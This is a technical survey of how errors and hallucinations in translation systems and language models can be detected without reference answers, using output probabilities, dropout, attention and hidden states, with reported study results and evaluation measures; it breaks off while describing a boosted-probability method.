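# Detecting a Model's Own Errors from Its Internal States, Without Reference Answers

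## What it means to detect an error without a reference

Error detection without references is the task of estimating whether the output of a language model or translation system is wrong when there is no known correct answer, or *reference*, to check it against. Machine translation researchers call this task *quality estimation* (QE), and researchers who work on general language models mostly call it error detection or hallucination detection. Some methods use numbers that the model already computes while generating text: the probability of each word piece, the attention weights, and the vectors inside its layers. A *detector* is a rule or classifier that turns these numbers into a score for how likely an output is to be wrong.

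Error detection is needed because fluent text can be wrong without any outward sign. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) quote an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika, which their system translated as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." The English is grammatical, and someone who reads no Estonian cannot tell that the translation leaves out the fish.

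Question answering has the same problem, and the models of late 2026 still have it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of short factual questions, each with a single answer such as a date, a name or a number. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the set-up, the model has no search tool, and the prompt instructs it to answer only if confident and otherwise to abstain. The firm then computes a *hallucination rate*,

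$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where *i* counts incorrect answers, *p* partially correct ones and *a* abstentions. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Leading models differ a great deal on this. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

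These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42% and comes to about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the benchmark's main index, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Working backwards from that score gives about 65% right and 17% wrong, so roughly one in five of its definite answers was false. Artificial Analysis could count these errors because it had a reference answer to every question, which an ordinary user does not have.

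### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current translation systems and language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), a study of error detection in four open models, uses the question of Connecticut's capital as an example. The same example can show where the signals come from. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Connecticut is".

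The software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has several *attention heads* that run in parallel. Each head computes its own *attention weights*, which sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed vectors from other positions. When the vector at the last position is updated, a large weight on "Connecticut" means that word's vector contributes a lot to the update. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The resulting vector for token *t* at layer *l* is a *hidden state*, written $h_{l,t}$.

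After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score $z_v$ for every entry *v* in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

If "Hartford" gets 0.8 and "Boston" 0.05, a system that always takes the most probable token writes "Hartford", and 0.8 is its *token probability*. The system appends the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The probability of a whole output *y* of *T* tokens, given the input *x*, is the product of the steps:

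$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A model computes many internal values that a detector could use. In Mistral-7B, one of the models studied by Orgad and colleagues, processing a single token produces 32 layer outputs of 4,096 numbers each, 1,024 sets of attention weights, and a distribution over 32,000 vocabulary entries. Most detectors use a small part of this data, and their designers have to choose which part.

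Neural translation research long relied on *encoder-decoder* models. The encoder processes the whole source sentence, and the decoder generates the translation token by token. The decoder attends separately to the source and to the translation so far, so researchers can measure how much weight each source word received. A *decoder-only* model, the usual design for general language models, has no separate encoder. Instructions, any source text and the answer form one sequence, and each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is therefore computed before the answer. If the model answers the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, that hidden state is the same both times, which is why Orgad and colleagues consider it inherently inaccurate for detecting errors.

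### Early confidence estimation

Confidence scores were widely studied in speech recognition before anyone tried them on translation. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) traces the first work on confidence estimation for statistical translation systems to Simona Gandrabur and George Foster in 2003. They worked on interactive translation, in which a program suggests how to continue a half-finished sentence, and used a neural network to combine several features into an estimate of whether a suggestion of up to four words was correct. That same year, a team at a Johns Hopkins University summer workshop studied confidence estimation for both single words and whole sentences. *Confidence estimation for machine translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) reports the team's results on Chinese-to-English output. The team proposed several definitions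 of a correct translation because it is not intuitively clear what counts as correct. Quirk, also in 2004, compared ways of training a sentence-level estimator and found that a small amount of hand-labelled data worked better than a large amount of automatically labelled data.

Ueffing and Ney developed the *word posterior probability*, an early example of using a translation system's by-products to detect errors. A statistical system of the time could output a list of its best candidate translations with a score for each. To compute the measure, one scales the scores to sum to one, then adds up the scores of all candidates that have a given word in a given position. Suppose the German "Wir können das machen" yields "We can do that" with probability 0.5, "We can make that" with 0.3 and "We could do that" with 0.2. The word "do" in third position then gets 0.7, and "can" in second position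 gets 0.8. Because the same word can appear in different positions in different candidates, Ueffing and Ney also tried looser versions that accept a word near its position or anywhere in the sentence. A word that scores at least a threshold *t* counts as correct, and any other counts as a possible error for a human editor to check.

QE later moved away from the translation system's internals. Fomicheva and colleagues report that by 2020 the best estimators were separate neural networks trained on labelled translations, which used no information from inside the system that produced them. Their own study used that internal information again, on six language pairs.

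### Where labels enter

Detecting errors "without references" always means using no correctness labels for the output being checked at test time. It often still allows labels for fitting the detector or for choosing its layer, attention head or threshold. Ueffing and Ney's detector, for example, needs no reference for the sentence it checks, but they chose its threshold on a separate development set where they could check which words were correct.

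A *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, needs labeled training examples. Orgad and colleagues have a model answer questions with known answers, compare each response with the known answer, and label it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. They train probes on these labels and use labels from a validation set to choose which layer each probe reads.

Such choices also affect methods that involve no training. Fomicheva and colleagues measured how well the spread of each attention head's weights, in every layer, tracked human scores. The best head did clearly better than an average over all heads. But finding the best head requires human-scored translations, and they concede that the method is "not fully unsupervised".

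| Detector | Reference at test time | Labels to fit it | Labels to choose layer, head or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the tokens (Fomicheva and colleagues) | no | no | no |
| Spread of attention in the best head (Fomicheva and colleagues) | no | no | yes |
| Word posterior probability with a threshold (Ueffing and Ney) | no | no | yes |
| Probe on hidden states (Orgad and colleagues) | no | yes | yes |

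A detector is *label-free* if it was fitted without examples marked right or wrong, as in every row of the table except the last. Researchers still need labelled outputs to measure how well a label-free detector works. This is fine if they chose the detector beforehand, but if they try twenty scores and report the one that did best on the test set, they have used the test labels to choose the detector.

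The difference matters in practice because labels tend to be missing where they would help most. Fomicheva and colleagues point out that large collections of translations with quality labels exist only for a small set of languages in limited domains, while translation quality lags in languages with little training data.

### What counts as wrong

A translation should convey what its source text says, but many different sentences can do this properly. Matching one human translation is therefore a poor test, and quality comes in degrees. In the study by Fomicheva and colleagues, three professional translators independently scored each sentence from 0 to 100. Scores of 0 to 10 meant an incorrect translation, 30 to 50 one with major mistakes, 51 to 69 an understandable sentence with typos or grammatical errors, and 90 to 100 a perfect translation. When the scores differed by more than 30 points,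 a further rater's score replaced the most divergent one, until the scores converged. The researchers then standardised each rater's scores by that rater's mean and standard deviation, to adjust for harsh and lenient raters, and averaged them.

A factual question usually comes without a source text and has one acceptable answer, perhaps in a few spellings. Software can often label the model's answer right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues use automatic rules for all but one of their ten datasets, and leave out cases in which the model refused to answer. Two-way labels still hide some judgement. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reference is 24.8, and 28.0 is plainly wrong, but their grading scheme counts 25 as partially correct, whereas a two-way label would have to mark it right or wrong.

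The two fields overlap somewhat. Orgad and colleagues' datasets also include questions with a supporting passage, arithmetic, and film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

*Hallucination* also means different things in different fields. In translation it means output that the source does not support, and in question answering it means output that is false. A translation that carries over a false statement from its source is therefore not a hallucination in the translation sense. The rates from Artificial Analysis concern factual errors. The human scores that Fomicheva and colleagues collected rate overall quality, and hallucination is only one of several reasons for a low score. Orgad and colleagues use the word for any error, including biases and failures of common-sense reasoning, and cite a 2024 survey that found 31 frameworks for defining it.

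### How researchers score a detector

Graded labels and two-way labels call for different measures. Translation studies mostly report the *Pearson correlation* between the detector's scores $s_i$ and the human scores $h_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(h_i-\bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar{h})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie on a falling one, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. A score for the likelihood of error should fall as quality rises, so papers often flip its sign before reporting it.

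The correlation depends on the translations as well as on the detector. If a detector reports the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and quality itself varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, *r* is about 0.89. If nearly all the translations are good and the standard deviation of quality is only 5, *r* falls to about 0.45, though the detector is no less accurate on any single sentence. Fomicheva and colleagues give this as the main reason for their low correlations on English–German, where the vast majority of translations were of high quality. This makes it risky to compare correlations across language pairs.

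For right-or-wrong labels, the common measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong outputs that the detector catches against the share of right outputs that it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold on the detector's score. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

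Suppose a detector gives three wrong outputs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right outputs the scores 0.5 and 0.1. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a wrong and a right output, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the wrong output scores higher, with a tie counted as half a pair. The wrong outputs at 0.9 and 0.6 each score above both right ones, which gives four pairs. The wrong output at 0.4 scores above the right one at 0.1 but below the one at 0.5, which gives one more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

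AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. However, it doesn't give users a cut-off for deciding which outputs to distrust, and finding one requires labels again. AUROC values also can't be compared with Pearson correlations, because guessing gives 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second. In question answering, most of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares come from different questions. A detector that only separates hard questions from easy ones will therefore order many pairs correctly, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

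## Reading translation quality from output probabilities

A translation system computes a probability for every token it writes, so quality estimation (QE) from those probabilities needs no second model and no labelled translations. Fomicheva and colleagues assumed that a translation tends to be better when the decoder assigns higher probability to its tokens. They showed that such estimates could compete with trained QE systems on the output of neural translation systems. They called the approach "glass-box" QE because it uses numbers from inside the system, whereas black-box QE uses only the source and the translation.

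### Six language pairs

To test this, the researchers needed many human-scored translations and the systems that produced them. Existing collections of 0-to-100 scores covered only a few hundred sentences per language pair, and outsiders could not run the translation systems. The team therefore trained six transformer systems and had professional translators score their output on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences per pair. The team used 7,000 of each pair's sentences for training supervised QE systems, 1,000 for development and 2,000 for two test sets, one of which it held back for later work. Every development and test sentence got six ratings, from two groups of three translators.

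The translation systems learned from very different amounts of text. The English–German system had 23.7 million sentence pairs and the English–Chinese system 22.6 million. Romanian–English had 3.9 million, Estonian–English 880,000, Sinhala–English 647,000 and Nepali–English 564,000. Average human scores ranged from 84.8 for English–German to 37.7 for Nepali–English.

### Scores from a single translation

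The simplest score is the *sequence log-probability*, the average log-probability of the tokens in the translation:

$$\text{TP}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x)$$

Dividing by the length *T* keeps long sentences from scoring low just because they have more tokens. A value of −0.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$.

TP uses only the probability of the token that the system wrote. The *entropy* of the softmax distribution also takes account of the alternatives:

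$$\text{Softmax-Ent}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary entry *v* at step *t*. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy of that step is 0.69. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65, although the chosen token's probability is the same.

An average can also hide differences between tokens, so Fomicheva and colleagues measured the spread of the log-probabilities within each sentence:

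$$\text{Sent-Std}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x)-\text{TP}\right)^2}$$

For example, in one four-token translation, every token has probability 0.61. In another, three tokens have probability 0.95 and the last has 0.16. Both have a TP of about −0.5, but the spread is zero in the first and about 0.77 in the second.

The team found a case of this among its Estonian–English translations. Two sentences had almost the same sequence log-probability, −0.50 and −0.48. Human raters gave the first 62 out of 100, the score of an understandable translation with some errors, and the second 1. Ranking by TP would put the useless translation slightly ahead. Unlike the first translation, the second had token log-probabilities that varied sharply from word to word, very high for common function words and low for content words. Function words such as "the" and "of" are easy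 to predict from English grammar alone, and their high probabilities can offset, in an average, the low probabilities of nouns and verbs that the system had little basis for choosing.

Across the whole Estonian–English test set, the spread correlated slightly less well with human scores (0.471) than plain TP did (0.486), so its advantage on one pair of sentences doesn't make it a better detector in general.

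### Monte Carlo dropout

Softmax probabilities tend to be too high, and a network can assign a high probability to a prediction even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore also tried *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout sets a random subset of a network's units to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting, and developers normally switch it off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input several times, so that each run uses a slightly different network. The less clearly the training data determine the answer, the more the outputs should vary between runs.

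The translation study used 30 runs with 30% of the units switched off, though going beyond 10 runs brought very little improvement on the development data. In each run the altered network scores the original translation again, which gives a value $\text{TP}_n$. The mean and variance over *N* runs are

$$\text{D-TP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{TP}_n \qquad \text{D-Var}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\text{TP}_n-\text{D-TP}\right)^2$$

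Another version lets each altered network write its own translation $h_n$ and measures how similar these translations are to one another:

$$\text{D-Lex-Sim}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(h_i,h_j)$$

The similarity function was Meteor, an automatic measure of how closely two sentences match in wording. Thirty translations give 435 pairs to compare. This version takes longer than the mean because the system has to generate 30 new translations instead of rescoring one.

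The system turned the Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika into one about a silver thread and a candle. The dropout versions of the network produced several other mistranslations, including "There will be a silver bullet and a candle from Tanzer" and "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." For a sentence that the system translated well, about a split between internal and external viewpoints, the dropout versions differed only in details such as "gap" for "split".

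### How well the scores matched human ratings

The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores on the 1,000 test sentences for each pair. Signs are flipped for measures where a high value should mean low quality. The last two rows are supervised systems.

| Score | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
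| Sequence log-probability (TP) | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Spread of token log-probabilities | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
| Dropout mean (D-TP) | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Dropout variance (D-Var) | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| Similarity of dropout translations | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
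| Attention spread, average of heads | 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| Attention spread, best head | 0.255 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 0.636 | 0.241 | 0.168 |
| PredEst (supervised) | 0.374 | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.685 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| BERT-BiRNN (supervised) | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

The dropout mean beat plain log-probability on all six pairs. The gain was largest on Estonian–English, from 0.486 to 0.642, and between 0.05 and 0.08 on the other pairs. The variance did much worse than the mean, which Fomicheva and colleagues attribute to the variance not reflecting how probable the translation was. A translation has a low variance if every altered network gives it an equally low probability.

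The attention scores were the weakest group. Words in different languages don't match one to one, so a decoder may spread its attention over several source words even when it translates correctly. Only the best single attention head, chosen using human ratings, performed nearly as well as the probability scores.

Both supervised systems learned from labelled translations. PredEst first learns to predict words in parallel text and then learns to score translations. BERT-BiRNN starts from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The dropout scores beat PredEst on most language pairs. They roughly equalled BERT-BiRNN on four of the six pairs, but BERT-BiRNN did clearly better on Romanian–English and English–Chinese.

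### Why the correlations differ between languages

English–German and English–Chinese have the best-trained systems and the lowest correlations, including for the supervised estimators, mainly because their translations vary little in quality. The middle half of the human scores ran from 80.7 to 92.7 for English–German, a range of 12 points, compared with 50.1 to 92.3 for Romanian–English. Two raters of the same English–German sentence differed by 13.7 points on average, so much of the variation that a detector would have to predict for this pair is disagreement between raters. The team had even picked English source sentences with few words in common with the training data to get more bad translations for the two high-resource pairs.

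The middle half of the scores for Sinhala spans more than 50 points, so low variation can't explain the modest results there. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the larger networks they used for Sinhala and Nepali may give less reliable probabilities, and that networks trained on so little text may overfit. They also conclude that label-free scores are more robust than supervised ones when data are scarce. The table supports this only in part. From Romanian to Sinhala, the supervised BERT-BiRNN drops by 0.29 and the label-free dropout mean by 0.23, but from Estonian to Sinhala the dropout mean drops slightly more, by 0.18 compared with 0.16 for BERT-BiRNN.

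### Unfamiliar text, other systems and longer training

A useful confidence score should drop when the system translates text unlike its training data. Fomicheva and colleagues tested this for Estonian–English by comparing held-out text from the training domain with the 500 Wikipedia sentences furthest from the training data, as measured by the encoder's hidden states. Average TP barely changed, from −0.440 on the held-out text to −0.445 on the Wikipedia sentences, which corresponds to a drop in typical token probability from 0.644 to 0.641. The dropout mean fell from −0.592 to −0.685, a statistically significant difference that corresponds to a drop from 0.55 to 0.50.

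The dropout mean responded to unfamiliar text, but the experiment only compared averages over two groups of sentences and included no human scores for them. It is therefore unclear how well the dropout mean separated good from bad translations within the unfamiliar text.

The team also scored several other systems' translations of 400 Estonian sentences. An *ensemble*, which averages the output probabilities of four transformers trained from different random starting points, gave the best translations and the highest correlation between TP and human scores, 0.538. The single transformer had a correlation of 0.526 with dropout and 0.482 with ordinary beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step. When it instead drew each token at random according to its probability, the correlation rose to 0.533, but the average human score dropped from 58.9 to 42.0.

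With 400 sentences, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of these differences are small compared with the noise. Random sampling may also produce a wider mix of good and bad translations, which by itself would raise the correlation.

Longer training can also make output probabilities a worse guide to translation quality. The researchers trained an Estonian–English transformer for 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested it after each one. They measured quality with Meteor, which compares output with reference translations, because having people score 60 sets of output would have been impractical. Quality levelled off, but the correlation between probability and quality kept falling. Once a network predicts most of its training tokens correctly, it can still lower its training loss by giving those tokens higher probabilities. This makes the probabilities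 less informative without changing the translations much. A developer who chooses the training length by translation quality alone could end up with a system whose probabilities are poor error signals.

### Dropout scores inside a supervised estimator

Within a year, label-free scores no longer matched the best supervised QE systems. The strongest system in the 2020 shared task, an annual public competition, was TransQuest, which fine-tunes the multilingual language model XLM-R on scored translations. In *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) report a correlation of 0.739 for a single TransQuest model on Estonian–English. They also give the same PredEst figures as the 2020 study, so the test sentences were evidently the same, and 0.739 is directly comparable with the dropout mean's 0.642.

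Output probabilities could still contribute to trained quality estimators. XLM-R reads the source and the translation together and condenses them into one vector. Wang and colleagues appended other features to this vector, including TP, the dropout scores, the similarity of the source to the translation system's training data, and the stability of the translation when they altered words in the source. A linear layer then predicted the human score from the combined features. With the best feature combination for each language pair, chosen on development data, the test correlation rose from 0.739 to 0.802 for Estonian–English and from 0.377 to 0.509 for English–German. Romanian–English, already at 0.881, gained less than 0.02.

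The features that did best alone were not always the most useful to add. On the English–German development data, the similarity among dropout translations had a correlation of 0.18 by itself, below TP's 0.21, yet adding it helped more than adding any other single feature. Wang and colleagues explain that XLM-R's vector already covers part of what the features measure, so a feature helps only to the extent that it adds new information.

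The results do not make clear how much of the improvement comes from the translation system's internals. For Estonian–English, adding the dropout log-probabilities raised the development correlation from 0.744 to 0.771, but adding the share of source phrases that also occur in the training data, which uses no internal signal, raised it by the same amount. Training was also erratic. Adding certain single features lowered the English–German correlation from 0.44 to below 0.15, which suggests failed training runs more than harmful features. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between features therefore mean little.

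### Finding the wrong words

A sentence score can tell an editor which translations to check, but not where the errors are. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested whether internal signals can point to the wrong words. They compared ten label-free scores across 12 translation directions, using three datasets that each pair human markings with an openly available model:

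- DivEMT has Wikipedia text translated from English into six languages by mBART-50, an encoder-decoder model. One professional corrected each translation, and the words that the professional changed count as errors.
- WMT24 has news, social media and speech transcripts translated in six directions by Aya23, a general language model with 35 billion parameters. Annotators marked the wrong stretches of text directly.
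- QE4PE has social media posts and biomedical abstracts translated from English into Italian and Dutch by NLLB, an encoder-decoder model with 3.3 billion parameters. Six professionals corrected each translation independently.

The researchers gave each model the same inputs as before and had it recompute the probabilities of its earlier translation, so the scores relate to the model's own errors.

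At word level, the dropout scores use the log-probability of each token instead of the sentence average. If $s_n=-\log p_n(y_t \mid y_{<t},x)$ is the token's *surprisal* in run *n*, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean over *N* runs, the dropout variance of the token is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_n-\bar{s})^2$$

Sarti and colleagues used ten runs. Their main measure was *average precision*. They ranked all tokens from most to least suspicious, calculated the share of errors among the tokens up to and including each true error, and averaged these shares. If a text has five tokens and the two wrong ones rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. In a long text, a random ranking scores about the same as the overall share of wrong tokens, so the chance level differs between datasets.

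| Score | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Token surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy of the output distribution | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Dropout mean of surprisal | 0.43 | not run | 0.24 |
| Dropout variance of surprisal | 0.47 | not run | 0.26 |
| Spread of attention, average of heads | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| XCOMET-XXL, default labels | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
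| XCOMET-XXL, error probabilities | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Human editors, average | no data | no data | 0.28 |

The probability scores were above chance everywhere, but not by much. Attention did little better than guessing, and it was also weak on whole sentences. The team also converted the hidden states of intermediate layers into word probabilities, a technique known as the logit lens. Even the best layer did not consistently improve on the final output.

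Dropout variance was narrowly the best label-free score for individual words wherever the researchers could run it, but it had been among the worst for whole sentences. One likely reason is that the sentence version takes the variance of an average. If some tokens become more probable in a given run and others less, the changes cancel out in the average, whereas the word version registers each one.

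The choice of measure may also have hurt the sentence version. Pearson correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, which a few very large variances can disrupt, while average precision depends only on rank. Wang and colleagues' development results fit this explanation. They used the standard deviation over dropout runs, which is the square root of the variance, and got 0.43 for Sinhala–English and 0.26 for English–German, compared with 0.31 and 0.16 for the variance in the 2020 test. The sentences were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

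### Supervised labels and human disagreement

XCOMET, the supervised system in the comparison, has up to 10.7 billion parameters and was trained on human quality scores and error markings. It normally labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. With these labels, its average precision was slightly lower than that of dropout variance. On the English–Italian part of DivEMT, 51% to 60% of the tokens that the two XCOMET sizes flagged were real errors, but the systems found only 26% to 32% of all errors. A yes-or-no label also can't rank tokens within each group, which lowers average precision. When Sarti and colleagues instead scored each token by XCOMET's summed probability for the three error labels, XCOMET outperformed every label-free score on all three datasets.

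The human figure of 0.28 should be read with the same caution, because it measures how well one editor's changes match those of the other five, and these changes are also yes-or-no marks. The editors averaged 0.41 on a different measure, the best F1 score at any threshold, compared with 0.37 for XCOMET with probabilities and 0.34 for dropout variance. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged tokens that are wrong and the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. The detectors' thresholds were chosen using the test labels, which inflates their scores.

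Editors don't agree on what needs changing. In the Italian data, one editor changed about 6% of the tokens and another about 22%, and the average precision of dropout variance ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 depending on whose changes counted as errors. One English sentence contained the phrase "jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps", and NLLB translated the idiom almost literally, as having to make one more jump. The editors reworded that phrase in different ways, and one replaced it with an Italian idiom about somersaults. Dropout variance was highest on "devono" (have to) and on the first piece of "salto" (jump), and close to zero on the words about installing Google Maps.

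Using several editors makes the evaluation steadier. Sarti and colleagues counted how many of the six editors had changed each token and correlated these counts with the scores. The correlation rose as they included more editors, and more steeply for dropout variance than for the other strong scores. This suggests that many editors would tend to change the tokens on which the altered networks disagree.

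### Error highlights for professional translators

The QE4PE translations come from an experiment by the same group on whether error detection helps the people who correct the text. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals edit the NLLB output under one of four conditions: no highlights, highlights from dropout variance, highlights from XCOMET, or highlights on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed. The team chose dropout variance after comparing several label-free scores with human edits, partly on the same texts, so the choice of method did depend on labels.

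Highlights can prompt edits, so the fairest test is to compare them with the changes made by translators who saw no highlights. For Italian, the dropout highlights covered 37% of the text those translators changed, XCOMET's covered 35%, and random highlights covered 18%. For Dutch, they covered 31%, 24% and 19%. The dropout method also highlighted more of the text (16% to 20%, compared with 12% for XCOMET), and a somewhat smaller share of what it highlighted needed changing.

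Before computing the highlights, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as wrong numbers and inverted meanings. Dropout variance highlighted every one of them in both languages, while XCOMET marked 62% and earlier editors marked 65%. Planted errors are easier to find than a model's own mistakes, because a person put in words that NLLB had not chosen. Translators fixed 60% of the planted errors with either kind of automatic highlight, so the better coverage did not lead to more corrections. Without highlights, they fixed 44%. Most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not been useful, including most of those who saw highlights from human editors.

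### Probabilities from large language models

Dropout has so far worked on older encoder-decoder translation systems, where it gives the strongest signal. Sarti and colleagues could not use it on Aya23, a general language model, because its layers contain no dropout. They also note that the method takes substantial computing power. The best label-free score for Aya23 was the entropy of the output distribution, which had an average precision of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for chance.

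In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) extended the WMT24 tests to a second language model, using translations from English into five languages by Aya23 and Llama3-70B. They set each threshold on 100 sentences per language and tested it on 534 others, which is closer to real use than choosing the best threshold afterwards. For both models, the average F1 was 0.12 with token probability and 0.13 with entropy. A random detector got 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B. On Llama3-70B's English–Japanese translations, token probability and entropy each reached only 0.04.

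The researchers also asked the models, in a separate prompt, to rate their confidence in each word of the translation, either as a number or as a phrase such as "fairly certain". The prompt did not mention that the translation was the model's own. For Aya23, the best kind of rating scored 0.13, the same as entropy. For Llama3-70B, ratings in phrases reached 0.17. The stated ratings were almost unrelated to the internal scores, with rank correlations below 0.2 throughout. The two methods may therefore identify different errors, which would make combining them worthwhile.

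Entropy did better on *calibration*, but this is little evidence that it can find errors. A method is well calibrated if tokens with a confidence of, say, 90% are right 90% of the time. Marashian and colleagues sorted tokens into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of tokens. Entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had the lowest average gap of all methods, at 0.06 for Aya23 and 0.05 for Llama3-70B. However, a random detector's F1 of 0.04 to 0.06 implies that only about 4% to 6% of the tokens were wrong, so rating every token as right with 100% confidence would give a gap of about the same size.

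A low token probability need not signal a mistake, because several valid translations compete for probability. Developers can strengthen the link between probability and quality through training. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025), Wu, Lei and Monz trained language models to make a translation's probability correlate with its quality, using Pearson correlation as the training objective. Afterwards, the models' probabilities predicted quality about as well as some leading supervised estimators, such as CometKiwi, and in some cases better. However, this training requires quality scores, which the original approach did not need.

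## Why probability and correctness come apart

A good translation can get low token probabilities because the model divides probability among several correct wordings, and a false answer can get high ones. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the first problem. The second is harder to fix because a confident error and a confident correct answer can have identical output probabilities.

### When several words are right

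Suppose a system is translating the German "Ich werde anfangen" and has written "I will". It gives "begin" a probability of 0.40, "start" 0.32 and "commence" 0.18, all of which are acceptable, and it writes "begin". That word's token probability would also be 0.40 if the other 0.60 were spread over dozens of wrong words. Entropy doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't take into account whether the possible words are acceptable.

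Softmax probabilities sum to one, so if *k* words are equally correct, a model can't give each of them more than 1/*k*. Suppose a 20-token translation is perfect, and five positions have three equally good options while the other fifteen have only one. An ideal system would give each chosen token a probability of 1/3 at the five positions and 1 elsewhere. The average log-probability would be −0.27, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.76, even though the translation has no errors.

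*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) describes how Whisper Large V3, a model that transcribes and translates speech, translated a Vietnamese sentence about elephants and giraffes approaching cars. The model gave the correct word "elephants" a high probability. Where it wrongly wrote "raccoons" instead of "giraffes", every option had a low probability. But the probabilities were also low after "Some animals", where a comma, "like" and "such as" were all reasonable continuations.

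The researchers then compared translation with transcription, which has only one correct text. When Whisper transcribed speech, most of the tokens it chose had probabilities close to 1. The probabilities varied much more when it translated, and only translation had steps with several leading candidates.

### Boosted probability

Dinh and Niehues' remedy is to give a token credit for the probability of its close competitors. At each step, their method works as follows:

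1. Sort the vocabulary by probability, so that $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$
2. Compare each probability with the next one down, and count the drop as large if

$$p_{(i)}-p_{(i+1)} > \max\left(0.3\,p_{(i)},\ 0.005\right)$$

3. Find the last large drop, at position *c*. The tokens from 1 to *c* form the leading group.
4. If the chosen token is in this group, its score is the group's total probability, $\sum_{j=1}^{c}p_{(j)}$. Otherwise it keeps its own probability.

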